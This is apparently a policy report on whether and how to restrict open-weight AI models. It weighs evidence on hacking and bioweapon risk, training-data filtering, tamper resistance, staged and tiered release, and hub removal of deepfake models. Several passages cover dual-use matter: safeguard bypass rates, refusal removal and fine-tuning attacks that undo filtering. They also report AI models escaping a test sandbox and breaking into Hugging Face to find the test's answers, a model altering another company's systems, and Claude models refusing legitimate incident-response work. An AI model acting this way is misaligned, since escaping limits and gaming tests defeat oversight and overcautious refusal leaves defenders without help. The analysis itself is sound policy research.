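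On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though defenders could benefit too.

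Fasano and colleagues published this on the website of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to present its own safeguards as better. But Z.ai's decision to delay its release supports the same conclusion, though warning that a model is powerful also helps advertise it. The evidence that open release adds hacking risk is therefore much stronger than it was in 2024, but it still comes from tests. To show that GLM-5.3 had caused more break-ins, investigators would have to link real attacks to particular models, which is very hard when the attacker runs the model privately.

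### Biology

The evidence is weakest for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models, compared with the internet, did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker has to do difficult practical work as well.

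CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a long but wrong protocol would have counted as a detailed answer.

A randomised laboratory trial published in 2026 came closer to measuring what AI adds in practice. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet-only group.

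This is only partly reassuring. With so few successes, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly ten percentage points in favour of the internet group to seven in favour of the AI group. The result is compatible with AI having no effect or doubling the success rate. The trial used models from mid-2025 and can't show how much a 2026 model would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

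Neither SaferAI's evaluation nor the trial measured the effect of publishing weights. SaferAI showed that an open model would attempt dangerous tasks and had some skill at them, but it did not show that real attackers would achieve more with the model than with what they already had. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it could not show how the effects of open and hosted models differ. A direct test would compare people using an open model whose refusals had been removed with people using a hosted model whose safeguards were working.

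People who agree about this evidence can still disagree about what to do. Those who want proof of added risk before restricting anything will oppose restrictions based on biological risk for now. Others will want developers to show that a model is safe enough before publishing its weights, because nobody can recall the weights if the proof comes later, and an engineered pandemic could kill millions.

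### Whether a restriction would reach the right people

A restriction can govern how people use a model, who may download it, or whether the developer publishes it. These three kinds of restriction work very differently against someone who intends to break the law.

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that this would do nothing about attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Limiting who may download the weights is also difficult. In 2023 Meta tried to give its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but people shared the weights on file-sharing networks.

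Keeping the weights private from the start is much more effective, but only until another developer publishes an equally good model. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, and Z.ai planned to release those of GLM-5.3, a stronger hacking model, about a month later. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, criminals would have waited only a few weeks for a better one. If every developer kept its weights private, the delay could last much longer, but that would require cooperation between rival companies and states.

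Withholding a model can help even if others soon catch up, as long as defenders have the ability first. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to act. Anthropic used the lag this way when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. That count is Anthropic's own, and the vulnerabilities were not necessarily fixed.

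The displacement argument is that restricting open models would make matters worse by moving use to places where nobody can watch it. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to get models through informal channels, countries to rely more on foreign cloud companies, and some users to move to providers outside Western regulation. If governments do offer an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, Gomes expects more users to stay where auditors can see them.

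Gomes bases this partly on the smuggling of AI chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people will work hard to evade controls on AI hardware, and weights are far easier to smuggle than chips. But it doesn't show how many buyers gave up trying to get chips, so it can't show that the controls failed overall.

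Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using publicly available AI tools their organisations had prohibited. The best known of these tools, such as ChatGPT, are hosted services, so OpenAI can see an employee's use of ChatGPT even when the employer can't. The survey therefore supports the claim that bans push people elsewhere, but not that they always end up somewhere less visible.

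Neither example involves restricting weights, which would probably affect honest and criminal users differently. A small business that lost access to new open models would most likely pay for a hosted one, where the operator can monitor requests. A criminal would be more likely to keep an old copy or get a new one abroad. Restriction could make honest use more visible and criminal use less so, which is nearly the opposite of what a regulator wants. But the criminal might still be left with a weaker model, so the displacement argument alone doesn't settle whether restriction helps.

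### What everyone else would lose

The technology industry made its case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and posted on Microsoft's website. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3's release prompted the letter. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* counted 25 signatories at first and 77 four days later. By August there were about 270, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

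The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions". Many of them would profit if it did. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run models themselves, and Meta and the French company Mistral publish open models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers, and investment firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that can't afford the leading hosted models. Anthropic, the best-known company that refused to sign, makes its money from hosted models. These interests are a reason to check the arguments on both sides, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

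**Competition.** Open weights let a start-up build a product without training a model or paying a leading developer for every request, and they make it easier to change supplier. Amodei agrees that they increase competition, at least for some uses. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among chip makers, and that open-model developers usually can't learn from users' conversations as the operators of hosted models can. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that drones and cars may need a model on board, because even a short delay in reaching a distant server can matter.

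Scientists need the weights to study how a model works internally. They also need a fixed copy to repeat an experiment, but companies regularly retire hosted models. A hosted model's safeguards can also block legitimate research, such as simulating abusive behaviour online. A developer could give selected researchers private access instead, but would then decide who could examine its product. But Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers tracing the origin of a model's biases need the training data as well, which most open-weight developers don't publish.

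Open-weight models can give countries some independence from foreign AI companies. Few countries could train a leading model of their own. Gomes cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the graphics chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent. A country without such clusters can still download a smaller model and adapt it to its language and laws. No foreign company could then switch off that copy, although the country would still depend on others for newer versions.

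If most people used a few hosted models, a handful of companies would have the power to decide what AI would and wouldn't do. Brookings warns that these companies could also capture their regulators and have rules written to keep out competitors. The letter's signatories add that a fault or break-in at one company could affect everybody who relied on it. Open weights reduce these risks, since anyone can change a model's behaviour or keep it running after its developer fails, but the benefit is limited because most modified models are still based on models from a few large developers. Amodei is more worried about an authoritarian state having the most powerful models. He argues that open weights are largely irrelevant to that risk, because such a state could train its most dangerous model in secret and never release it.

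The signatories also claim that open release benefits security, which would weaken the safety case for restriction. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first turned to Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help investigate. Brookings reports that the Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2.

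This is a real advantage, but only one case. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by giving trusted investigators a version with fewer restrictions, although a company under attack may not have time to apply. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Amodei expects the imbalance to be worse in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years.

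How many of these benefits a restriction would lose depends mainly on which models it covers. A ban on all open weights would lose nearly all of them. A rule covering only the few models with dangerous abilities would keep available the small models that make up most downloads, including those that run on drones or in countries with little hardware. It would still lose some benefits, because a model such as K3 puts more pressure on the leading developers than a hundred small ones do. On present evidence, the case for a narrow rule is fairly good for hacking risks and more speculative for biological ones, and the case for a general ban is poor for both.

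### Accidents with closed models

Supporters of open weights point out that the most serious incidents disclosed in 2026 involving AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) came from closed models. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Hugging Face break-in resulted from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, run on models whose refusals had been weakened. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped their isolated environment through an unknown flaw, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a misconfigured test, was also closed.

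These cases are strong evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, and they support close supervision of the companies that build the most capable models. They are much weaker evidence that open models are safer. Closed developers have the strongest models, so they are likely to be the first to run into new kinds of accident. They also keep records of their tests, whereas if an agent built on GLM-5.3 broke into a company from a private server, the victim might never learn which model it used.

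The incidents also began as accidents during testing, whereas most of the argument for restricting weights is about deliberate misuse. An open-weight developer can have the same kind of accident before releasing a model. After release, anyone with a suitable server can repeat the test with the refusals removed, weaker isolation than OpenAI's, and no developer's security team to stop it if it goes wrong.

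## Conditions on releasing model weights

A developer can't recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them, so a government has to impose any requirement meant to affect every copy before publication. It could require the developer to build in safeguards that are hard to remove, test what a criminal could turn the model into, or widen access in stages.

Techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models are immature. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems. Three are about choosing training data, three about training models to resist tampering, four about testing modified models, three about staged release, and three about tracing models after release. For example, researchers don't yet know whether a model can pick up a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless, or which of the many possible modifications a tester needs to try.

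Casper and colleagues also read what ten leading developers had published about their most popular open-weight models of 2025. Six at least mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing a maliciously modified version of its model, gpt-oss. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some may have done more than they reported, but a regulator would have had no way of knowing.

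### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove documents about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. If the developer instead trains the finished model to refuse questions on the subject, the knowledge stays in the weights, and someone else can recover it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed mainly in whether the researchers had filtered the text.

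The filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then estimated whether each of the others was about the dangerous subject or just ordinary biology. This took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8 to 9 percent of all documents.

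The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

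To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over as many as 10,000 steps (single adjustments of the weights). The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after training. They also did not regain the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on unrelated encyclopedia text, which is closer to what an honest business would do.

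The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The longest attack used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They hope that getting good data will be the real obstacle, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how good it would have to be.

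A filtered model can also use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models about a scientific paper and supplied its summary, the models answered well. This is less of a concern when a person has to find the right paper, since that person could read it without the model's help. But many models now search the web themselves. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained without a subject would also search it badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

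Some biological models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text, and can predict how a mutation will affect a virus. Their developers usually publish the weights and have relied mainly on filtering the training data to prevent misuse. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of this kind in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Among the unfiltered models, larger ones were much better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. The filtered models improved only about 36 percent as much with size (with a wide margin of error, from 13 to 60 percent), but they improved nearly as much on other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the effect of filtering, and some others showed almost none.

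Filtering therefore became more effective as the models grew, and reversing it became more expensive. But even the largest model regained its ability to predict viral sequences after further training on the missing proteins. This took $47 to $79 of computing time, less than half a percent of the computation used in the model's original training.

Developers may be able to raise this cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and periodically adjusted the weights during training to make the model worse at predicting such text. A model with 1 billion weights then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. Medical text stood in for dangerous material, and the method may not work as well on much larger models. A twentyfold increase would raise the cost of a $100 attack to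 $2,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not an organised group.

### The contrary result from gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, using filters built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. They removed the refusals from both models and expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well.

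The two findings conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject, whereas OpenAI's comparison mainly tested the effect of halving some datasets. A model trained on 500 copies of a fact instead of 1,000 can still learn it. gpt-oss and o4-mini also differed in other ways that could have hidden a small effect, while O'Brien and colleagues could attribute any difference between their own models to the data.

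But O'Brien and colleagues worked with weak models. They stopped training once the unfiltered version scored 50 percent on the original test, and never taught the models to follow instructions or reason at length. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remained. The evidence supports thorough filtering as an inexpensive and useful condition for narrow scientific knowledge. A developer's statement that it "filtered the data" is not enough without details of how much it removed and what effect this had.

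### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that a model gets from a small share of its training documents, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. A general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, doesn't depend on rare facts. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text sometimes became easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some idea of bad behaviour to avoid it.

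Hacking requires some specialised knowledge, but much of it is general skill. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, run tools and try something else when the first attempt fails. It learns most of these skills from ordinary programming.

Wallace and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained gpt-oss further on 264 hacking puzzles. Its results on a separate set of professional-level puzzles improved only slightly, and the gain could have been due to chance. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and dropped promising approaches too soon, faults that have little to do with security. Any developer would want to fix them in a programming assistant, and the same fixes would make the model better at hacking.

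A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would therefore have to remove a lot of text about programming, and few people would want the model. It would also take knowledge away from defenders, who need to understand an attack to stop it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive skills as an open problem. A regulator could still ask developers not to train a model specially for finding vulnerabilities, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but general progress in programming would bring much of that ability a little later. A release condition aimed at hacking therefore has to rely more on testing and timing than on the training data.

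### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model harder to change. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing whenever the text is on an unwanted subject. In other methods, the developer simulates repeated attempts to fine-tune the model towards harmful behaviour and adjusts the weights so that each attempt makes less progress.

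Papers introducing these methods often report that the models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Independent testers get much worse results. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests, and many fail within dozens. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The methods probably fail because this kind of training hides an ability without removing it, so a little more training brings it back.

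Even well-meaning users can undo these safeguards. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. A hospital that fine-tuned a model protected this way on its clinical notes could remove the protection without noticing.

Circuit breaking did help where filtering was weakest, against questions that came with the answer in an accompanying document. Models with both safeguards resisted these questions better and generally did best across the attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Teaching a model false biology, in the hope that it would give criminals wrong answers, produced no convincing benefit, and further training on the false material often raised the filtered models' test scores.

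It would make more sense for a law to specify a result than to order developers to use tamper-resistant training, because they could easily satisfy such an order with a method that fails within an afternoon. For example, the law could require that a model stay below a certain level of ability after testers have spent a certain amount of money and expert time trying to raise it. The developer could then choose its own safeguards. It would also need to know the requirement before it started training, because a developer that discovers a bad filter at the end may have to retrain the model from scratch.

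### Testing the model an attacker would have

Most safety tests measure how the developer's version of a model behaves. This is reasonable for a hosted model, since customers use that version behind the operator's filters, but it leaves out the versions that other people will make of an open-weight model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. Removing refusals costs little and doesn't require much expertise.

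Testers who assume a model will be modified start by defining the attacker. Wallace and colleagues imagined one with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could modify it substantially. OpenAI's staff then played the attacker, removing the model's refusals and training one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

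The biology results show how misleading a test of the unmodified model can be. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so a regulator who saw only that score would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability. The modified version scored above the human experts. Some of the difference came from removing refusals and some from additional ability.

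The modified model did less well on other tests. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3, whose refusals had also been removed, on only one of the company's four biology tests, and by a single point. It never outscored o3 on hacking tests, and neither model could get through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being discovered on a live system.

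Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI examined whether an attacker could modify it to reach the level the company's internal rules call "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. It also examined whether the release would add much to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

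Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much risk releasing gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because their training sets were small, they used fairly simple tools, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers will also have better tools in a year, and OpenAI can't change the published weights when they do. Such a test therefore gives a lower bound on what someone could eventually do with the model.

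A regulator should leave a wider safety margin for open weights, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A hosted model can be acceptable at a higher level of ability because its operator's safeguards reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues argue that the warning level has to be lower for open weights, which lack those safeguards.

Small increases in risk add up over many releases, so Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider a model's total risk, not just the risk it adds.

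OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and decided whether it had passed. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, collaborated on some of the biology evaluations. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this leaves the decision to a company's private rules without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable tests.

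A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford such tests if they were compulsory, but most universities and small companies could not. Public bodies such as AISI and CAISI could run the tests for them if given the weights before release. The requirement could also apply only to models that did well in a cheaper first round, which would exempt the great majority of releases.

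### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer lets a limited group use the model, or offers it as a hosted service, before publishing the weights. If something goes wrong during this period, the developer can still correct the model or decide not to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues see this period as a chance to find unexpected uses and improve the safeguards. The developer might also let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, where it can see how people try to change the model.

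Moonshot in effect delayed the release of Kimi K3's weights by offering it only as a hosted model for eleven days, though it had already announced when it would release them. A delay makes a release safer only if the developer uses the time to look for problems and is prepared to postpone. A regulator could require the developer to report what it found and to wait longer after a serious incident.

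Offering a model through a hosted service before releasing its weights is better at revealing accidental harms than deliberate misuse. If the hosted model gives dangerous medical advice, thousands of ordinary users may encounter the fault within days. But a criminal who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks has a strong reason to wait and use the model where nobody can monitor it. A trial period with little sign of misuse is therefore weak evidence that people won't misuse the model later. The delay can still help defenders if they use the time to find and repair flaws.

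Researchers have looked for technical arrangements between hosting and publication. In a split deployment, the user runs some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest. The two sides have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if there are few of them. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, but K3 is more than 10,000 times as large. A third possibility is to lock a model to approved hardware, but that would require special chips that many small developers and users don't have. So for large models, the practical options are still ordinary hosting and controlled access.

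### Tiers of access

Staged release controls when people get a model, while a tiered scheme also controls who gets it and may stop short of full publication. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered scheme in which the degree of openness depends on how safe the developer can show the model to be. It describes four levels of access, though it doesn't number them.

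| Access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Publish a better version, but not recall old copies |
| Vetted download | Researchers whose credentials someone has checked | Choose who gets the first copies, but not guarantee that they stay private |
| Sandbox | Researchers and developers, who work with the model without receiving its weights | Monitor use, correct the model and end access |
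| No release | Nobody outside | Keep full control, provided the weights are not stolen |

Open download would remain normal for most models. The vetted level is for powerful models with clear scientific value. Özcan and colleagues compare it to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive records under security rules. The comparison is limited because a stolen medical database harms the people in it, while a single leaked copy of a model's weights ends the restriction for everyone, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Sandboxes avoid this problem because researchers never hold the weights. But they also prevent some of the research that makes open weights valuable, unless the operator lets researchers inspect and modify the model.

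Özcan and colleagues leave the testing methods and the scores required for each level to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and infrastructure. They suggest a safety case as one way to present the evidence, a document in which a developer makes a precise claim and explains how the evidence supports it. For open download, a developer might claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help with known pathogens even after $1 million of hostile fine-tuning. Testers would then try to disprove the claim. For a sandbox, the developer could rely partly on monitoring and would have to show less about the model itself.

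Each developer currently decides for itself whether to release a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues give two examples from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons and applied stricter protections. DeepSeek let anyone download an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. That index doesn't measure how useful a model is for making weapons, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and there was no common test that could have shown whether R1 was as useful for this as Opus 4.

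Setting the thresholds will be difficult. Safety institutes have different priorities, and Özcan and colleagues describe Singapore's as more interested in applications than in the risks of the most advanced models. Tse and colleagues, writing more than a year later, say that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They suggest considering together where people will use the model, who might attack with it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. Because society's ability to cope can change, a model that is too dangerous to release this year might be safe to release next year, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find.

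When the evidence is unclear, there is a good argument for starting with limited access, because a developer can publish weights later but can never take them back. Limited access excludes people who are unlikely to pass the vetting, such as independent researchers and start-ups in poorer countries. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may become too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them. A regulator should at least have to review decisions to restrict access at fixed intervals, or a temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

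### Developers out of reach

All of these conditions bind only developers that a government can reach, and a criminal needs only one good model from a developer that ignored them. Suppose six developers can produce a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 90 percent chance of meeting the conditions. If they decide independently, the chance that all six will comply is only 53 percent. With three developers, it rises to 73 percent. In practice, the decisions would influence one another. An order from Beijing could make most of the Chinese developers comply at once, while competition for market share could lead several of them not to comply.

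The usual argument for such conditions is that few organisations can train a strong model from scratch, and most other open-weight models are variations on theirs. If the original models had thorough filtering, their thousands of derivatives would usually inherit it, so a regulator wouldn't have to find the derivatives or their makers. Negotiation is also easier with only a few developers, but their small number doesn't give an American or European regulator power over a company that does no business there. Export licensing and agreements between states raise separate questions.

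Some Chinese developers are at least willing to discuss conditions. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They accept that users can strip out safeguards, that nobody can reverse a release, and that developers should set lower warning levels for open weights. The framework applies only to models whose dangerous abilities are near the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else. Z.ai had also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights three months earlier.

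This evidence weakens the argument that Chinese companies would never accept limits, but it doesn't show that they would accept burdensome ones. The framework is voluntary, one of its two sponsors is a company it would restrict, and two weeks is a short delay. It would be stronger evidence if Z.ai kept a model's weights private after the model failed a test.

Incomplete coverage matters less for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Conditions that prevent accidents help the users of every model that meets them, whatever other developers do. A hospital that builds on a filtered model is safer even if unfiltered models exist. Partial coverage mostly delays deliberate misuse, perhaps by only a few weeks or months.

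Strict conditions could also backfire. If American and European developers had to keep their best models private, more users would build on models from developers that had made no such promises. Less demanding conditions carry less of this risk. Filtering took less than 1 percent of O'Brien and colleagues' training computation, testing the modified model costs a leading developer little compared with training, and a short hosted trial delays release by a few weeks. Governments could reasonably require all three measures from the most capable developers within their reach without waiting for the rest of the world. Withholding a model altogether is a much greater burden on the developer and its users, and it achieves little against criminals if a similar model is about to appear elsewhere.

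## Duties on model hubs, hosting companies and suppliers of computing power

A developer in Beijing may ignore a release condition set in Brussels or Sacramento, but many Europeans and Americans will still get its model through businesses under the jurisdiction of their own courts. These are mainly model hubs, hosting companies and cloud companies, which depend on a few chip designers. There are far fewer of these intermediaries than deployers, although each sees only part of what people do with a model.

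| Intermediary | How concentrated | What it can see | What it can refuse | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | One dominant site and some smaller ones | Files, descriptions, and the accounts that upload and download them | Uploads, downloads and accounts | Copies on other sites and private machines |
| Hosting company | Many firms, but customers often reach them through a few marketplaces | Requests and answers | A model, a customer or a single request | Customers who change host or run the model themselves |
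| Cloud company | A few very large firms and many small ones | Who pays, for how many chips and for how long | A customer | The content of the work, and machines that customers own |
| Chip designer | Nvidia and a few rivals | First buyers, and the location of some chips | A sale | Resold chips and most chips already in use |

### Removing models from hubs

The best evidence on hub rules comes from image models. Civitai is a site where people share modified versions of open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 versions that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Nearly all of them produced realistic pictures of a particular person. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

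The researchers also read the names and descriptions of about 15,000 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They classified roughly 2,080 as deepfake models, 96 percent of which depicted women, and found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

Most of the celebrity versions were LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which are small add-ons trained to change a model's output while leaving its original weights unchanged. According to the tutorials and descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read, someone can make an adapter from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

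Hugging Face's rules already banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet the researchers found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai had nearly 1,900 in the same sample. Its rules banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but not models capable of making them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual sample images. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but Civitai also specialises in images, and the researchers selected models on the two sites in different ways.

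Civitai did better with a rule it enforced at upload. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there for realistic pictures of children. But they relied on the models' names and descriptions, and *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful uses, found that some developers disguise the telltale words. Searching for such words also catches innocent models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted more than 29,000 models that matched terms associated with abuse on the two sites, but the terms included "realistic" and "girl".

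Banning persistent uploaders could help. About half of the 2,804 people who posted celebrity models posted only one each, and the other half posted 96 percent of the total. One account posted 975. A banned user can open a new account, but would have to rebuild an audience and upload everything again.

Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies. In May 2025 it lost its card processor and had to pause card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it banned all models designed to depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. But payment companies are an awkward substitute for a regulator because they don't have to publish their reasons or hear appeals. Their pressure had also led Civitai to ban depictions of several sexual fetishes,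 according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

Many of the removed models soon reappeared. Civitai had given uploaders a short warning, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. They then uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, which is difficult when models are hard to find. Of the 942 repositories that *Monet* examined, three-quarters held files from several different models, a third held more than 100 files each, and many lacked a meaningful description.

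Other sites exist to preserve what hubs delete. *Monet* found 997 harmful models that Civitai had removed but that anyone could still download from an archive, CivArchive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed links posted by users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, to 1,451 sexual image models. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63 percent of the models there had disappeared from Hugging Face or Civitai at least once. People often use archives to find what other sites have removed, so this percentage is probably much higher than the share of all removed models that survive.

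None of these studies measured whether fewer people used the models after their removal. Someone who has to find an obscure archive first may give up, particularly if they were only casually interested. But removal does little to stop a determined user, which is why *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends stopping harmful models before publication.

Hubs could catch more copies of a removed file if each sent the others a digital fingerprint of it, as internet companies already do with known images of child abuse. If Civitai had shared these fingerprints in May 2025, Hugging Face could have blocked every unchanged copy automatically. An uploader could evade the check by altering a file slightly, but would have to do so for thousands of files. An archive that exists to keep removed models would presumably refuse to take part, and a regulator might have to act against its web host instead.

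Removal may work somewhat better for large language models, because they are harder to store. A single copy of Kimi K3 takes up more space than 5,000 image add-ons, which would total about one terabyte at a plausible 200 megabytes each. Few hobbyists would keep a copy of K3 in case it was removed, but the companies that host it have copies, and people can share large files without a hub.

### Access gates, model cards and provenance

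A hub can also control downloads. Hugging Face lets developers gate a model, so that users have to log in, accept terms and sometimes wait for approval before downloading it. This gives the developer a list of the people who downloaded the original, though some may have used false names. Someone can still upload a modified copy without a gate, unless the hub applies the same gate to every version.

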